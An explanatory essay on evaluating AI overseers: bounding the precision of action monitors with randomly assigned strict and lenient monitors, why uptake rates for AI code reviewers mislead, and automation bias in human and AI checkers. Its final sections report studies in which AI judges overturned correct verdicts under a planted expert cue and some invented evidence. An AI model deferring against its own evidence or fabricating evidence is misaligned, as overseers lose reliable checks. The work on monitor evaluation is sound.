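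*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) proves the general rule that the lower bound is the highest of the judges' lower figures and the upper bound is the lowest of their upper figures. It also proves that the data can't narrow this range further without more assumptions. If more lenient judges would release everyone that stricter judges would, the most lenient judge's figures give both bounds. But a stricter judge who disagrees about whom to release can narrow the range. For example, a third judge who released 800 defendants, of whom only 50 missed trial, would lower the upper bound to 250.

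These bounds hold even if the judges relied on unrecorded information, such as a defendant's manner in court, but they require that defendants be assigned to judges independently of their risk. That can fail when experts choose their own hours. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, note that staff on a child-abuse hotline may get very different calls at night and at weekends.

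Judges who differ in strictness also make it possible to test an algorithm. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced a method for this called contraction. The algorithm starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and detains the 200 it rates riskiest. That leaves 700, the same number the strict judge released, and the records include what each of them did. If 70 of them missed trial, compared with 100 of those the strict judge released, the algorithm did better than the strict judge. Chen and colleagues report that this method, which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues also applied to bail in 2018, showed that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. But contraction can only test a rule that also detains everyone the lenient judge detained. If the algorithm would have released some of the 100 defendants the lenient judge detained, there are no recorded outcomes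 to check those decisions against.

### Getting one number from the judges

Researchers can estimate a single rate by treating the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, something that shifts a decision at random and affects the recorded outcome only through that decision. In the example, the lenient judge released 200 more defendants than the strict one, and 80 more missed trial. Dividing 80 by 200 gives a missed-trial rate of 40% for the additional releases.

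The 40% describes only the borderline defendants, whom the lenient judge would release and the strict judge would not. They are riskier than average: at that rate, 400 of 1,000 defendants would miss trial, and the bounds already rule out anything above 280. Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio is right for everyone only under a further condition: any unrecorded information that makes a defendant's release depend more on the choice of judge must be unrelated to the defendant's risk. They consider this too strong for most real settings, since judges use such information because they think it indicates risk.

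A milder assumption is that the 40% rate also applies to the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge detained, which brings the 180 known cases to 220. This total is probably still too low, because even a lenient judge thought these defendants too risky to release. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all defendants of each race, including those who stayed in jail. They needed these averages to measure how much of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants reflected a difference in risk.

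Judges may also differ in the conditions they set for release, such as supervision or money bail, and these may affect whether the defendant turns up. The lenient judge's records then don't show what would have happened to the same people under the strict judge's conditions. A judge may also be lenient on some charges and strict on others. In *Distortion of Justice*, Stevenson (2016) found that the magistrate who was most lenient on shoplifting was the strictest on robbery. Some defendants would then go free only under the judge who is stricter overall, so the 40% no longer describes a clear group of people. Comparing judges separately for each type of charge would avoid some of this.

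Even an outcome that is known for every defendant, such as whether the court convicted them, can be affected by the decision to detain them. Stevenson estimates that pretrial detention raises the chance of conviction by 6.6 percentage points, from an average of 50%, mostly because more defendants plead guilty. A risk score that led to detention would therefore be a self-fulfilling prediction, and would look more accurate when tested against convictions.

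### Cases on which experts agree

Comparing judges reveals nothing about a defendant whom every judge would detain. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose trusting the experts in such cases. They studied 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. A call worker decides whether each case needs investigation. The outcome, whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years, is recorded only for investigated cases.

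The method first trains a model to predict the call workers' decisions. Where the model gives less than a 5% chance of investigation, the researchers assume that the call workers were right and record the case as "no removal". They use inverse probability weighting for the rest. On the real data this made little difference to overall performance, because call workers rarely dismissed a case with that much certainty. It helped a lot on partly artificial data, where a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the cases that experts had dismissed. But the researchers constructed those data so that the experts were right, which means the result doesn't show how often real experts are right.

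De-Arteaga and colleagues extended the method in 2021 to check whether a confident prediction of the experts' decisions reflects many experts or just one or two. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out. If every call worker wrongly dismisses a certain kind of family, the method records that mistake as fact, and a model that copies it will score well.

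### When bounds are enough to choose

Even a wide range can help answer a practical question. Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,459 loan records with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans the officers refused. Inverse probability weighting did about as well as making no correction for the hidden outcomes. Models trained to limit the worst error possible within the range did better, and their advantage grew as the officers relied more on hidden information. These models did better than the exact method even when the condition for an exact answer held, probably because that method has to estimate a ratio that is unstable in practice.

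Bounds can also show that one overseer is better than another when nobody knows how accurate either is. In the earlier example, a monitor blocked 200 of 10,000 actions. Suppose a full review of the other 9,800 shows that it missed 40 bad ones. A new monitor makes only 15 errors on those 9,800 actions but would have allowed 20 of the 200 blocked ones. The old monitor does best if all 200 were bad, and even then it has 40 errors in total, while the new one has 35 (15 plus 20). The new monitor therefore makes fewer errors whatever the blocked actions would have done. If the two had disagreed on 30 blocked actions, the old monitor's best case would be 40 errors against the new one's 45, and the comparison would be undecided.

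Liu and colleagues use the same idea in a more demanding setting. They fill in every missing outcome in the current algorithm's favour and check whether some alternative still does better for each of two groups of people, without widening the gap between the shares of the two groups that receive a given decision. If one does, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups however the missing outcomes would have turned out. Their theorem still requires every kind of case to have some observed outcomes of both sorts. A monitor that blocks everything above a fixed score doesn't meet this requirement. Their October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply the method to real data.

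### AI monitors in place of judges

Several AI monitors with different thresholds could replace the judges, as long as tasks are assigned to them at random. Suppose a company randomly assigns each of its agents' tasks to a strict or a lenient monitor, each monitor checks 10,000 actions, and the company discovers any harm they do. The strict monitor blocks 300 actions, and 50 of the actions it allows do harm. The lenient monitor blocks 100, and 130 of the actions it allows do harm.

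The 200 additional actions that ran under the lenient monitor therefore included about 80 harmful ones. Of the 300 actions that the strict monitor blocks, between 80 and 180 would have done harm, depending on how many of the 100 that both monitors block are harmful. The strict monitor's precision is between 27% and 60%, and its recall is between 62% and 78%. If the company had used only the strict monitor, it could not have ruled out any precision from 0% to 100%.

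Monitors are better suited to this than judges in one respect. The company can log everything a monitor reads, so no unrecorded impression influences the decision. It can also run both monitors on every action to learn exactly which actions the strict one would have blocked. It should assign whole tasks to a monitor rather than single actions, because an agent may retry a blocked action. If each attempt went to a randomly chosen monitor, a repeated harmful action would soon reach the lenient one.

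Monitors are also more consistent than people, which makes it harder to learn from their decisions. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) argues that inconsistent human decisions help algorithms learn, because they let through some candidates whom a consistent recruiter would always reject. A monitor with a fixed threshold never makes such exceptions, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) cites earlier research showing that this can lock in a poor policy. To fill the gap in observed outcomes completely, evaluators would have to deliberately release some of the actions that every monitor blocks.

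Adding monitors doesn't help if an action needs approval from all of them, since together they act as one stricter monitor. It also doesn't help much if they are the same model with different thresholds, because the most lenient one then determines both bounds. Monitors built on different models could narrow the range, as the third judge did, provided they don't all block the same harmless actions. In any such comparison, the company lets some harmful actions run in order to learn from them. In the example, about 80 ran that the strict monitor would have stopped.

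## What does user uptake say about an AI reviewer?

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program. Colleagues usually comment on it before anyone merges it into the main code, and AI reviewers now comment too. The author can edit the code, reply or do nothing, and the platform records the response. Companies that make AI reviewers often publish the uptake rate, the share of comments that users act on, as evidence that the comments are good. But a comment gives the author a reason to edit the code, so an AI reviewer helps cause the edits that count in its favour.

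*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that code authors made changes after 52.7% of comments from OpenAI's AI reviewer, "often assisted by Codex", the company's own coding agent. The rate was 46% when Codex had written the whole change and 53% when a person had. The reviewer and the code generator are the same underlying model, so the reviewer might miss its own mistakes. OpenAI takes the similar rates as a sign that this hasn't seriously weakened the reviewer.

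Atlassian, which makes the code-hosting service Bitbucket, counts a review comment as successful if an engineer changes the commented lines in the next commit (a saved set of edits) and resolves the issue. Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) report in *RovoDev Code Reviewer* that 38.70% of comments from the company's AI reviewer were successful, compared with 44.45% of comments from human reviewers. The tool ran for a year in more than 1,900 code repositories and posted over 54,000 comments, but both rates come from one week in July 2025.

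GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes two signals from real pull requests: thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and whether authors resolve flagged issues before merging. GitHub doesn't report how often authors resolve them. OpenAI also reports reactions, and more than 80% of them were positive. Atlassian's engineers rarely clicked reaction buttons, so reactions may reflect the views of a small and unusual group of users.

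### Rates from independent studies

Studies of public GitHub projects report very different uptake rates, partly because they define uptake differently. The largest academic study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers, and *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) studied older tools. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that draws on more than 500,000 pull requests and ranks competing products. Two of its authors work for companies whose products it ranks.

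| Study | What counts as uptake | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the comment thread as resolved | 54.8% (Codex), 67.2% (Cursor), 72.9% (Copilot) | No figure |
| Zhang and colleagues | An AI judge matches the comment to a problem that the author later fixed | About 60% | No figure |
| Sun and colleagues | An AI judge finds that later edits dealt with at least part of a specific, actionable comment | 0.9% to 19.2%, depending on the tool | 60.0% |
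| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code is closer to the reviewer's suggested code than to the original | 16.6% | 56.5% |

The strictest definition of uptake, which counts only adopted suggestions, misses some good comments. Zhong and colleagues checked 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had drawn replies. They found that 28.7% were wrong, but 24.0% identified a real problem that someone fixed in another way. If that 24.0% held for all unadopted suggestions, counting the alternative fixes would raise AI uptake from 16.6% to about 37%. It may not hold for suggestions that drew no reply, because about 85% of the conversations an AI reviewer starts end without one and nobody knows why.

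Thread status is an unreliable sign of whether a developer accepted a comment. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions under comments that nobody had marked as resolved and found that developers had accepted the comment in 114 of them. A developer can also mark a thread as resolved without fixing anything.

The gap between AI and human reviewers also reflects factors other than quality. At Atlassian, a colleague must review every change before it merges, so ignoring a colleague's comment can hold up the work, while ignoring the AI reviewer's comment doesn't. On the other hand, many human comments don't ask for an edit. Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of human comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it.

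### How uptake depends on the users

Suppose users accept 90% of correct comments and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of a reviewer's comments are correct, its uptake rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. If only 20% are correct, the rate is 26%. Uptake ranks the two reviewers correctly because the users can usually tell correct comments from wrong ones. If a coding agent applies every comment instead, both reviewers have an uptake rate of 100%.

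In general, let p be a reviewer's precision, a the share of correct comments that users accept, and b the share of wrong comments that they accept. The uptake rate is

U = pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b).

For two reviewers with the same acceptance rates, subtracting one uptake rate from the other removes the lone b:

U₁ − U₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(a − b).

So the gap in uptake equals the gap in precision times the difference between the two acceptance rates. In the example, a 60-point gap in precision times 0.8 gives a 48-point gap in uptake. The next table shows the same two reviewers with different users.

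| Who responds to the comments | Correct comments accepted | Wrong comments accepted | Uptake at 80% precision | Uptake at 20% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users | 90% | 10% | 74% | 26% |
| Careful users with time for only half the comments | 45% | 5% | 37% | 13% |
| Careful users for half the comments, an agent that applies everything for the rest | 95% | 55% | 87% | 63% |
| Users who can't tell good comments from bad | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
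| An agent that applies everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a company began passing half of the worse reviewer's comments straight to an agent, that reviewer's uptake would rise from 26% to 63%, even though its comments were no better. It would then seem almost as good as the better reviewer did with careful users.

A published uptake figure is little help in estimating precision unless we also know how often authors accept correct comments and how often they accept wrong ones. OpenAI's 52.7% uptake would mean a precision of about 53% if authors accepted 90% of correct comments and 10% of wrong ones. It would mean 87% if they accepted 60% and 5%, and only 25% if they accepted 90% and 40%. OpenAI doesn't publish these rates, or say how often Codex made the edit. Uptake can still be meaningful when Codex makes the edit, since an author may read a comment, agree with it and then ask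 Codex to write the fix. The problem is edits that Codex makes before anyone has judged the comment.

The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's comparison of AI-written and human-written code. If people accepted 90% of correct comments and 10% of wrong ones on both types of code, uptake of 46% on AI-written code and 53% on human-written code would mean precision of 45% and 54%. But people who let Codex write a whole change may also be more willing to let it apply a wrong comment. If they accepted 30% of wrong comments instead of 10%, the reviewer's precision on Codex-written code would be 27%. If they were instead more likely to ignore both correct and wrong comments, precision could be the same for both types of code. OpenAI calls the comparison a proxy and acknowledges that the two sets of changes may differ.

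### Atlassian's comment filter

Atlassian also uses uptake to decide which comments to post. A large language model drafts comments on a pull request, and another model checks them for factual errors. A smaller language model then estimates how likely each remaining comment is to lead to a code change. Atlassian fine-tuned this smaller model on more than 50,000 of its reviewer's earlier comments, each labeled by whether a code change followed. The tool posts only comments that score above a threshold, which the company chose by testing different versions on real users.

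These labels record only whether the author later changed the line under the comment, though Atlassian calls them "ground truth" in a post about the filter. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer points out that a function accepts negative quantities when it should accept only positive ones. The author first reformats the line without fixing the problem, and later blocks negative numbers but not zero. A rule that looks only for changed lines would count the problem as solved after the reformatting. In artificial code histories that Alenezi built to test such rules, this one marked a problem as resolved in 72.9% of the versions where it was still present. That figure is not an error rate for Atlassian's tool, whose users may rarely make such edits.

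The filter can still learn something useful from the labels. Engineers are more likely to edit a line if the comment names a specific fault than if it only asks "Is this the best way?" If they usually ignore wrong comments, the filter can also learn which types of comment tend to be wrong.

The filter can't determine whether a particular comment is right, because its input is only the comment, without the code. Suppose the AI reviewer writes "This value can be null here" about two functions, and the warning is true of only one. The filter gives both comments the same score. If engineers often add an unnecessary null check to be safe, the labels also train the filter to score this warning highly even where it is false.

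Atlassian never sees how engineers would have responded to comments that the filter blocked, which is the selective-labels problem again. If the filter wrongly learned to block a type of comment, that type would disappear from later training data. Posting a few randomly chosen blocked comments would reveal such mistakes.

Atlassian's tests of the filter are hard to interpret for a similar reason. When the company extended the tool from a few repositories to all of them, uptake fell from about 40% to 33%. It recovered after Atlassian retrained the filter on about 53,000 comments instead of 10,000. The company describes this as a recovery in precision, but a filter trained to predict uptake should raise uptake even if engineers often accept bad advice. Uptake also stayed steady when Atlassian replaced the model that drafts the comments, and the company concludes that the filter works well with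 different models. But the new model's drafts may have been more or less accurate than the old one's, while the filter kept selecting comments that engineers would act on.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues removed each check in turn. Without the uptake-trained filter, the share of AI comments that resembled a human reviewer's comment in both place and meaning fell by 15 percentage points. Removing the factual check made little difference to that share. But they measured only resemblance to human comments, so the factual check may still have removed false AI comments.

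### What users know that graders don't

The best argument for measuring uptake is that the person who wrote a change often knows things an outside grader doesn't, such as what the code is for and which risks the team has accepted. In a talk with the same title as the paper *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired as graders found it hard to judge comments on other people's code. But authors can also misjudge comments on their own code. Trębacz described dismissing a comment as wrong, then investigating for an hour and finding that it was right. An author with less time would have ignored the comment, and it would have counted as a failure in the uptake rate even though it was correct.

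Uptake also provides far more data than expert grading can. Zhang and colleagues compared their half a million pull requests with a set of 50 in which experts had listed the faults. They ranked 11 tools by uptake, which they call precision, and again by precision against the experts' list. The rankings had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With so few tools, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94, so the result supports only a broad ordering. It does suggest that the developers in the data were better than chance at telling good comments from bad.

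Those developers were not typical, though, because the benchmark by default excludes pull requests with no human activity after the AI review, and these were more than half of the pull requests reviewed. The share with human activity ranged from about 32% to 61% depending on the tool, and was lowest for tools that typically run inside automated coding systems. The 0.69 therefore may not hold where agents handle most of the comments.

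Daily data can also reveal when a tool changes. Zhang and colleagues found eight abrupt shifts in the tools' scores, five of which matched the makers' release notes. For five of the shifts, they also had results on the expert-labelled set from before and after, and the score on that set moved in the same direction each time. A sudden change in uptake is therefore a good reason to run a controlled test.

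### Missed bugs and easy comments

The uptake rate doesn't count bugs that the AI reviewer misses. Suppose a program contains 100 bugs. A cautious reviewer posts ten comments, nine of them correct, and a thorough one posts 100, of which 60 are correct, with each correct comment identifying a different bug. With careful users, the cautious reviewer has an uptake rate of 82% and the thorough one 58%, even though the cautious reviewer missed 91 bugs and the thorough one missed 40.

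A cautious reviewer can be preferable because people stop using a noisy tool. OpenAI gave up some recall to reduce false alarms for this reason, and GitHub's reviewer makes no comment in 29% of its reviews. But uptake doesn't measure how many bugs a cautious reviewer misses. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of reviewers, lists AI comments' failure to catch all important issues as the first challenge.

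Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate recall by counting the problems that developers fixed without a matching comment from the tool. This count still leaves out bugs that both the developer and the tool missed. When they combined this estimate with uptake in a single score, the resulting ranking of the tools had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the ranking on the expert-labelled set.

Scoring by uptake also favors comments that are easy to act on. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a developer resolved a comment was whether it included replacement code, which GitHub lets the developer apply directly. Long comments were resolved less often. Sun and colleagues found that short comments with code snippets led to more edits. This could partly reflect quality, since a reviewer that understands a problem is better able to write the fix. But a spelling correction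 is easier to accept than a warning about a flaw in the program's design, and each counts as one comment.

Ready-made code and a confident explanation can make a wrong comment more persuasive too. Suppose a reviewer has 60% precision but writes so convincingly that users accept 90% of its correct comments and 50% of its wrong ones. Its uptake rate is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%, the same as that of the reviewer with 80% precision and careful users. The rule for comparing two reviewers fails here because it holds only when users respond to both in the same way.

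Accepted suggestions can also have drawbacks that uptake doesn't measure. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions added about 0.22 statements to the code on average, twice as many as adopted human suggestions, and made it more complex. Some of that extra code may have been necessary, but an adopted suggestion counts as a success in the adoption rate whether or not its extra code was needed.

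### Evidence that depends less on users

Expert grading can show whether comments are correct even if nobody acted on them. Zhang and colleagues asked experts to assess 150 comments and counted 60.7% as identifying real issues. Across 11 tools, this share had a correlation of 0.69 with uptake, but it ranged from 36% to 86%, while uptake ranged only from 45% to 71%. The formula predicts a narrower range for uptake, but chance could also explain the difference, because the experts graded as few as six comments for some tools.

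This check was less independent than the comparison with the experts' list of faults. The experts didn't see the AI judge's decision, but the code they saw included edits the developer had made after the review. They rated 36 comments as fully accurate. Another 55 counted as real issues because an expert had called them partly accurate and noted that a later edit had fixed the problem. The developer's response was therefore part of the evidence for more than half of the comments that counted as correct.

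Scoring a reviewer against a list of expected comments creates a different difficulty, because the reviewer may find a real problem that isn't on the list. In the expert-labelled set, Zhang and colleagues found 41 concerns that at least three independent tools had raised but the experts had not listed, and many of those they inspected were real bugs. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) deals with this by classifying an AI comment as confirmed if a human reviewer raised the same issue, plausible if it is factually correct but matches no human comment, and fabricated if it describes something false.

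Tests on known bugs can measure recall, which neither uptake nor the grading of posted comments can do. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models patches for Django, a widely used web framework, including 55 that looked plausible but were wrong. The models approved fewer of the wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. Approving a wrong patch is a mistake regardless of what a developer would have done next. The paper warns that the models may remember fixes to public code, so the error rates could be higher on new private code.

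The source of the known bugs also matters. OpenAI tested its reviewer on serious issues that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and the code's authors had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of them, but the test leaves out every bug that the earlier reviewer missed or raised without convincing the author. A test using bugs that caused failures in use, or that engineers planted, would not depend on what an earlier reviewer found.

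Later bug fixes can reveal some reviewer mistakes that uptake doesn't. Suppose two reviewers with 80% and 20% precision each post 100 comments, and an agent correctly applies all of them. Both have 100% uptake, but the first reviewer's comments remove 80 bugs and the second's only 20. If both sets of code started with the same number of bugs, engineers should later find more in the code that the second reviewer checked. As with the release gate, counting later failures measures the benefit of the reviews rather than the precision of the comments.

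OpenAI says fewer merged changes now need follow-up bug fixes, but it gives no figure. Better coding models or more careful engineers could also have caused the decline. A company could separate these explanations by having the AI review a random selection of changes and comparing how often those changes and the rest later need bug fixes. Meta similarly used a randomised trial to test AI-written fixes.

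## Is a check still independent once the checker has seen the verdict?

Expert grading avoids the weaknesses of uptake only if the expert forms an opinion before seeing the overseer's verdict. People tend to favour suggestions from automated systems, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who has already read the verdict may adopt it, in which case the verdict is partly being checked against itself.

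Suppose a reviewer working alone would agree with an AI judge on 70% of cases. With the verdict on screen, the reviewer copies it in 40% of cases and judges the rest as before. Agreement is now 40% + 60% × 70% = 82%, although the judge is no better. In general, if c is the share of cases the reviewer copies and a is the agreement on the rest, measured agreement is

A = c + (1 − c)a.

A reported agreement rate of 82% could therefore come from a reviewer who copies nothing and independently agrees on 82% of cases, or from one who copies the verdict on 64% of cases and agrees on only half of the rest. Copying inflates agreement more if reviewers copy mainly when they are unsure, because they would otherwise have disagreed most often on those cases.

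Deference inflates measured precision and recall too. The release gate described earlier had a true precision of 47% and a true recall of 80%. Suppose an engineer could identify every fault but copies the gate's verdict on 40% of the changes. The engineer then confirms 36 of the 90 false alarms and overlooks eight of the 20 missed faults, so measured precision rises to 68% and recall to 91%.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this inflation. They asked crowdworkers to tag 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid-19, using 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each quote, and a majority vote decided which tags counted as correct. The study scored GPT-4's tags by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The same tags scored 0.47 against the votes of people who had worked alone and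 0.79 against the votes of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Agreement among the annotators would not have exposed the problem. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five people also chose rose from 8% without suggestions to between 28% and 38% with them, depending on how the screen displayed them. The assisted tags can't be used to measure how good GPT-4 is, though they aren't necessarily worse than the unassisted ones. The task was subjective, and some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked.

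### What happens when experts see a wrong suggestion

Expertise only partly protects checkers from being swayed by a verdict they have seen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which let the radiologists build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

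| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a hospital had used these ratings to check the AI, very experienced radiologists would have corrected only five or six of its 12 mistakes, and inexperienced ones two or three.

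The experiment doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because the researchers had no comparison with unaided reading, as Diagnostic Imaging reported. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated, so the results describe how radiologists respond to advice presented as coming from an AI, not to a real product.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers typically found 71% of these on their own but only 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking showed that they also examined the images slightly less closely when using it.

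The AI had found the other 26 cancers in the set, so its true recall there was 26/40, or 65%. If the readers recognised all 26, estimating the AI's recall from their decisions instead would give about 72% with the unaided readings and 83% with the assisted ones. Both estimates are too high because readers miss some of the same cancers as the AI, and the assisted estimate is higher because readers who have seen the AI's output miss more of them.

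False alarms had a different effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Readers may have dismissed the marks and been reassured that the AI had marked nothing else. They had also already read the same images without the AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false alarms swayed inexperienced readers of brain scans but not very experienced ones. An expert can examine a false alarm and reject it, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to examine. An overseer's recall may therefore be more prone to this kind of inflation than its precision.

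### AI judges that read an earlier verdict

Companies often use a second AI model to check the first, but the second can also defer to the first one's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on messages that a smaller model had sorted into compliant, borderline and prohibited. The smaller model had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the label, but only 25 when its prompt included the wrong label. When it was given false labels for messages it had judged correctly, it switched to the false label in 17 of 167 cases.

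In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges are harder to mislead when they can gather their own evidence. Four models judged whether AI agents had completed their tasks. The judges had the full record of each agent's work and could run code, query databases and inspect files. The roughly 980 agent runs came from five datasets: database, file-management and web-research tasks from AJ-Bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and software repairs from SWE-Bench Verified. Automated checks supplied the correct verdicts.

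Each judge assessed every run three times, and the majority result was its verdict. The researchers then repeated the process with one added sentence claiming that a domain expert had already screened the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

| Judge | Accuracy without the cue | Correct verdicts overturned by the cue | Wrong verdicts corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
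| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

The judge that was most accurate without the cue also lost the most correct verdicts. Rates across datasets ranged from 3% for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs to 77% for Qwen3 on database tasks, though the 77% is based on only 47 verdicts.

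In most of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. In one database task, the judge confirmed that the agent had correctly transferred all 200 customer records, then marked the run as a failure in deference to the expert. A panel of AI models that compared the judges' records put 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful reversals and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's in this category. The other two models more often cut their investigation short or invented evidence.

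The expert cue, which was unusually forceful, overturned 31% of correct verdicts on average, but a casual remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the run still overturned 11%. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 marked which types of error a run contained. When a note credited a domain expert with finding errors, the judge added 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked, compared with 38% when the note credited an earlier AI judge. An AI auditor that reads the first AI's verdict is therefore likely to lean towards it, though less than it would towards an expert's.

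Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Written advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A checklist that demands evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that audits "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

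The one-line instruction worked best, but the people who wrote it knew what the cue would be. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiments, a similar warning prevented any net loss of accuracy on the compliance messages but did not reduce the effect of an earlier score when GPT-4.1 graded a summary. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that effect larger. Leaving the first verdict out of the second judge's prompt is safer when the purpose is to test that verdict.

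### When the person assessed adopts the verdict

Hiding the verdict from the reviewer isn't enough if the person under assessment has seen it. Suppose an AI system infers from someone's messages that they are anxious and tells them so. A month later they fill in a questionnaire, and their answers indicate anxiety. The inference may have been right, but R. S. Kim argues in Springer Nature Communities' *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (2026) that it may also have produced the agreement by changing one of four things:

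- **The person's condition.** The AI's advice to avoid stressful situations might make them more anxious.
- **Their self-understanding.** They might feel the same as before but now call the feeling anxiety.
- **Their expression.** They might change how they talk or behave, which is the evidence that other people and AI systems go by.
- **How institutions treat them.** A clinic might add the label to their file, where the next clinician reads it before making a diagnosis.

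Kim makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often these changes occur. Kim also doesn't assume that people know their own minds better than an AI does. Someone who adopts the AI's description may have learned something true about themselves.

Researchers could measure part of the effect by telling only a random half of the people what the AI had inferred. Suppose that 60% of the people it classed as anxious report anxiety if they aren't told, and 75% do if they are. Disclosure then accounts for 15 percentage points of the apparent accuracy. The questionnaire alone can't show whether disclosure made people more anxious or only changed how they described themselves. To find out, researchers would need another measure, such as an assessment of behaviour by someone who hasn't seen the inference.

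Reviewers can change in a similar way after working with an AI for a while. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" 53% of the time, although the correct figure was 50%. An AI trained on their answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

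A new group of participants then worked with this AI. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the AI, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Among their first answers, given before they saw the AI's answer for that set, the share of "more sad" rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. They had learned the AI's bias and were applying it to new cases. People who worked with other humans showed no such drift.

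In another experiment, an accurate AI had the opposite effect. Participants estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points while they worked with it. Participants underestimated how much a biased AI had influenced them, so asking reviewers whether they feel independent is not a reliable test. These were quick perceptual judgements, and reviewers may drift less when they have time to study written evidence.

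### How to keep the check independent

The simplest remedy is to collect a rating before the reviewer sees the verdict, and to keep that rating even if the reviewer later changes it. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians checking an AI judge not see its score, its confidence or one another's ratings on the first pass. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, twelve experts rated 12 videos, first alone and then with the AI's scores and reasons. The person who set the final reference scores had also read the AI's comments. Because the study had kept the experts' unaided ratings, it could separately compare the AI with a consensus of those ratings.

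The study also planted errors among the AI scores that the experts saw. Researchers can use such errors to estimate how much reviewers defer to the AI. If reviewers reject 90% of a certain type of error when they work alone but only 54% when it appears as the AI's verdict, they are copying the AI about 40% of the time. This estimate may not apply to an overseer's real mistakes, which could be more plausible than the planted ones.

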